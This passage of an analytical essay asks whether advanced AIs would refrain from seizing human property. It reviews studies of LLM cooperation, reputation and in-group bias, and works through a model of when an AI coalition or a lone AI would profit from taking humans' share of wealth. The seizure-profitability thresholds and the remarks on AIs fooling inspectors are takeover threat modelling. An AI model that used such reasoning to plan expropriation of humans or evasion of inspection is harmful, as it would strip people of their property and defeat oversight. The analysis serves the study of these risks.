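Computer scientists have studied a simple version of mutual inspection, the open-source game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In one example, two players get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they betray each other, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. In a single round, betraying always scores higher than cooperating. But if both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither gains by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then betray it and leave that player with at most 1 point. This arrangement is fragile,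 because each program would also betray one that does the same thing in slightly different code.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 where programs were so bad at analysing each other that the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at analysing programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. But skill at reading code doesn't show that AIs could read each other's intentions, because people wrote those programs line by line, and nobody writes the billions of numbers in a large neural network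 that way.

### What past conduct would still tell them

AIs would have to infer from past conduct whatever they could not check. In an earlier example, other AIs put the chance that a particular AI was trustworthy at 90%, and lowered it to 47% after that AI robbed a human. The table adds an inspection, which the AI passes. The inspection is equally accurate for trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs.

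| Accuracy of the inspection | Chance that the AI is trustworthy, before the robbery | After it |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 90% | 47% |
| 88% | 98.5% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

With an 88% accurate inspection, the robber still looks fairly safe to deal with, but the robbery raises the chance that it is untrustworthy from 1.5% to 13%. That would matter to anyone about to entrust it with a fortune. With a 99.9% accurate inspection, other AIs could practically ignore the robbery. These figures assume that an untrustworthy AI is not especially good at fooling inspectors. If it were, the inspection would be less informative and the AI's record would be more useful.

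Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, rewrite their programs over ten rounds. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and much less later, when they responded to the history of play. The code had not become useless, because the agents could still read the opponent's previous program while writing their next one. But past conduct was useful too, even in a game with full transparency.

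The precedent argument works only if AIs learn from how others have treated third parties, and current models are poor at this. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player has an incentive to cheat, and told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved.

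| What the players had to help them | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A new partner each round, with a record of its games and of its earlier partners' games | 23% |
| A new partner each round, with a record of its own games only | 32% |
| The same partner for several rounds | 59% |
| A mediator that could play on their behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that set payments for particular actions | 80% |

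In the experiment, contracts and mediators worked best, and AIs could use both without including humans. But the experiment enforced every contract automatically, and real AIs would need a court or a treaty bot to do that. Reputation worked poorly, which may be partly due to the models' mistakes. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a full record could in theory support complete cooperation if the game is likely enough to continue. Yet the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. More capable AIs might use reputations better.

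*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports signs of this. Chen put agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them share points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version, the agent's records showed that the member of its own group had been stingy towards it and the outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group.

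In another version, a member of the agent's own group had cheated. On 14 of the 15 models, agents gave the cheater nothing but treated the rest of the group much as before. If advanced AIs reacted the same way, an AI that robbed humans alone would damage its own reputation without making AIs distrust each other in general.

### Whether "human or AI" would be the obvious line

The legal-norm channel depends on whom AIs think the rule against taking protects. Assadi considers whether it might protect only AIs with a superhuman ability to coordinate. He thinks such a rule would be hard to use if AIs had many different levels of skill, presumably because there would be no natural cut-off. A weaker AI would then have to worry about whether the rule protected it.

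He also expects humans and AIs to work together in mixed organisations, which would make "human or AI" a less natural division. Mixed ownership alone may not protect humans much. A company's share register records who owns each share, so AIs could cancel the humans' shares and leave their own untouched. Humans who worked for the company would be harder to exclude, but only while their labour had value.

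Several experiments have tested whether today's models favour AIs over humans. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) asked models to choose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a model. The researchers published a larger version in 2025, with five models and a set of films. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that the models in that version chose AI-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did.

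Laurito and colleagues interpreted their early results as evidence of possible implicit discrimination against humans. Żatuchin re-analysed the 2025 data and found no clear sign that models preferred their own text to other models' text. The average difference was about 2 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance, and the data would almost certainly have revealed a difference of 5. So the models shared a preference for AI prose. That preference is weaker than loyalty to AIs, because the test relied on style and did not label the authors. Human sellers could benefit from it by having a model write their advertisements. Those who didn't might lose business, but that would not be a seizure of their property.

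Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, did label the other participants. They showed 12 models a question and the same wrong answer from seven others, and measured how often a model abandoned its own answer to agree. Models did this 13.3% of the time without labels, 17.4% when the others were labeled as AI assistants, and 11.8% when they were labeled as human. The difference between 11.8% and 13.3% is small enough to be chance.

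The models adopted a wrong answer less often when it came from an AI in a rival family, only 6.9% of the time. This somewhat supports Assadi's view that AIs might divide among themselves before they unite against humans. But agreeing with a wrong answer is very different from sharing property, and most of the differences disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to property, in which 64 agents, divided into two groups, allocated points. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but the bias vanished when the experimenters described the other group as human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm about humans that the models learned. If they are right, the agents' restraint did not come from fear of a precedent, and it would protect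 human property only if later AIs inherited the norm.

### How a line becomes real

In Chen's experiments, a group's name mattered less than what agents had seen its members do. The name alone made most models favour their own group by about 6 points out of ten when they couldn't keep the points themselves, but by only about 2 when they could. When Chen gave agents invented histories, those that had seen everyone share equally hardly favoured anybody. Those that had seen their own group favour the other group also favoured the other group, on all 15 OpenAI models.

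Even models that seem fair could learn to favour their own group. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when it saw a history from real play. When it saw an invented history in which each group favoured its own members, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was less affected, favouring its own group by 0.8 points.

If advanced AIs behaved like this, decades of respect for human property would make them more likely to keep respecting it, as Assadi hopes. But from a few unpunished seizures they could learn that AIs take from humans without learning that AIs take from each other, and the legal norm would then weaken only for humans.

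Punishment could prevent this. Chen had two members of a group persecute a third while the rest went along with it. Agents that only watched lost about half as much attachment to the group as the victims did. The victims' attachment recovered more when the rest of the group later reprimanded the culprits in public than after an apology or the return of the stolen points. This fits Bentham's view that an unpunished offence weakens the rule. However, the victim belonged to the onlookers' own group, so we can't tell from this result whether AIs would be alarmed to see an outsider robbed.

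AIs that condemned theft among themselves might also disagree about what they owed to the defenceless. In Glass's game, a powerful player reads the other player's written strategy and then either splits 60 points equally or takes them all. A language model determines what each strategy implies, and every strategy plays both roles. Two of the nine strategies represent opposing norms. "Cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who shares with takers, including players who share with everybody. "Chivalry" takes from anyone who would take from players who share with everybody.

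In Glass's scoring, each extra point is worth less the more points a player already has. A robber therefore gains from robbing one generous player only about a fifth of what it loses when one Chivalry player refuses to share with it. One Chivalry player is enough to make robbing up to five generous players unprofitable.

Glass then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, from 2,000 random starting points. The generous players died out in about 80% of cases and survived under protection in the rest. The outcome depended mainly on how common the two norms were at the start. A norm that protects the defenceless can therefore sustain itself among selfish players, but it has to be common enough at the start. The generous players also had an advantage that humans might lack, because each sometimes held the power and shared when it did.

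These tests don't reliably predict how a model would behave in a different setting. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated societies for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions. Four used a single model each and the fifth used a mixture. The results ranged from stable self-government to the collapse of the entire population, and the same models behaved differently in the mixed society than in the single-model ones. Because there was only one society of each kind, some of the differences may be due to chance.

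The step from these agents to advanced AIs is even bigger, because advanced AIs would have lasting goals and real fortunes at stake. Today's agents mostly divide points they can't spend, in short games. Their habits come from human writing and from their developers' training, and a later AI with different training might share none of them.

### How much alarm would deter a coalition

The risk premium restrains AIs only if they own assets that will pay off far in the future, or if they depend on investment by others. An AI that can build its own factories and power stations might not mind if others stopped building theirs. Assadi wants AIs to be able to own shares, land and bonds, and owning these would give them more reason to care. Once AIs had taken everything from humans, all the investors would be AIs, so the premium would depend on how much they had come to fear each other.

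An original illustration, not taken from any published model, shows how much extra fear it would take. A coalition of AIs owns everything except a share s, which belongs to humans, and can seize that share at no cost. All property together pays D a year. Before the seizure, the coalition's part is worth (1 − s)D/(r + h), by the formula for the value of an asset at risk of seizure. Afterwards the coalition owns everything, but the hazard has risen by Δh for every owner, so its wealth is D/(r + h + Δh). It ends up poorer if

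Δh > (r + h) · s / (1 − s)

The table gives this threshold in percentage points a year.

| Share that humans own | r + h = 4.1% | r + h = 20.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 20.1 |

If humans own 5% and r + h is 4.1%, the coalition loses when the yearly hazard rises by more than about 0.22 percentage points. Starting from 0.1% a year, that rise would increase an owner's chance of losing an asset within thirty years from about 3% to about 9%. The second column describes much less patient AIs. A booming AI economy could make them impatient by letting them double their money elsewhere every three or four years.

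If the group line holds, Δh is close to zero and the deterrent vanishes, however little humans own. But AIs might be unsure whether the line would hold. In the case where humans own 5% and r + h is 4.1%, suppose a broken line would raise the annual hazard by 2 percentage points, which would cut the value of all property by about a third. The seizure would then make the coalition poorer on average if the line had more than about a 15% chance of breaking.

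A fall in output could deter the coalition even if the line were certain to hold. If the seizure permanently reduced D by more than 5%, the coalition would lose more than it had taken. But weaker AIs would be unlikely to cause such a fall by going on strike if they felt safe.

### A lone AI and a coalition

The threshold is much higher for one AI that acts alone among many. If it owns a share w of all wealth and can take the humans' share for itself, the seizure makes it poorer only if

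Δh > (r + h) · s / w

With w at 1%, s at 5% and r + h at 4.1%, the hazard would have to rise by 20.5 percentage points a year to make the theft unprofitable, compared with 0.22 for the coalition. The thief keeps everything it takes, while other AIs bear most of the fall in property values and so would have a reason to stop it. The thief would have little reason to hold back unless it expected them to punish it.

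An AI with no rivals has nobody to alarm, so none of the four channels would restrain it, whatever share humans owned. Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of copies as one AI if they all work towards the same end, so by their definition a coalition whose members merged would become a lone AI. AIs that expected to merge soon would have less reason to worry about setting a precedent, since none of them would own separate property afterwards. They might still care about their property before the merger if it determined how much weight the merged AI would give to their goals.
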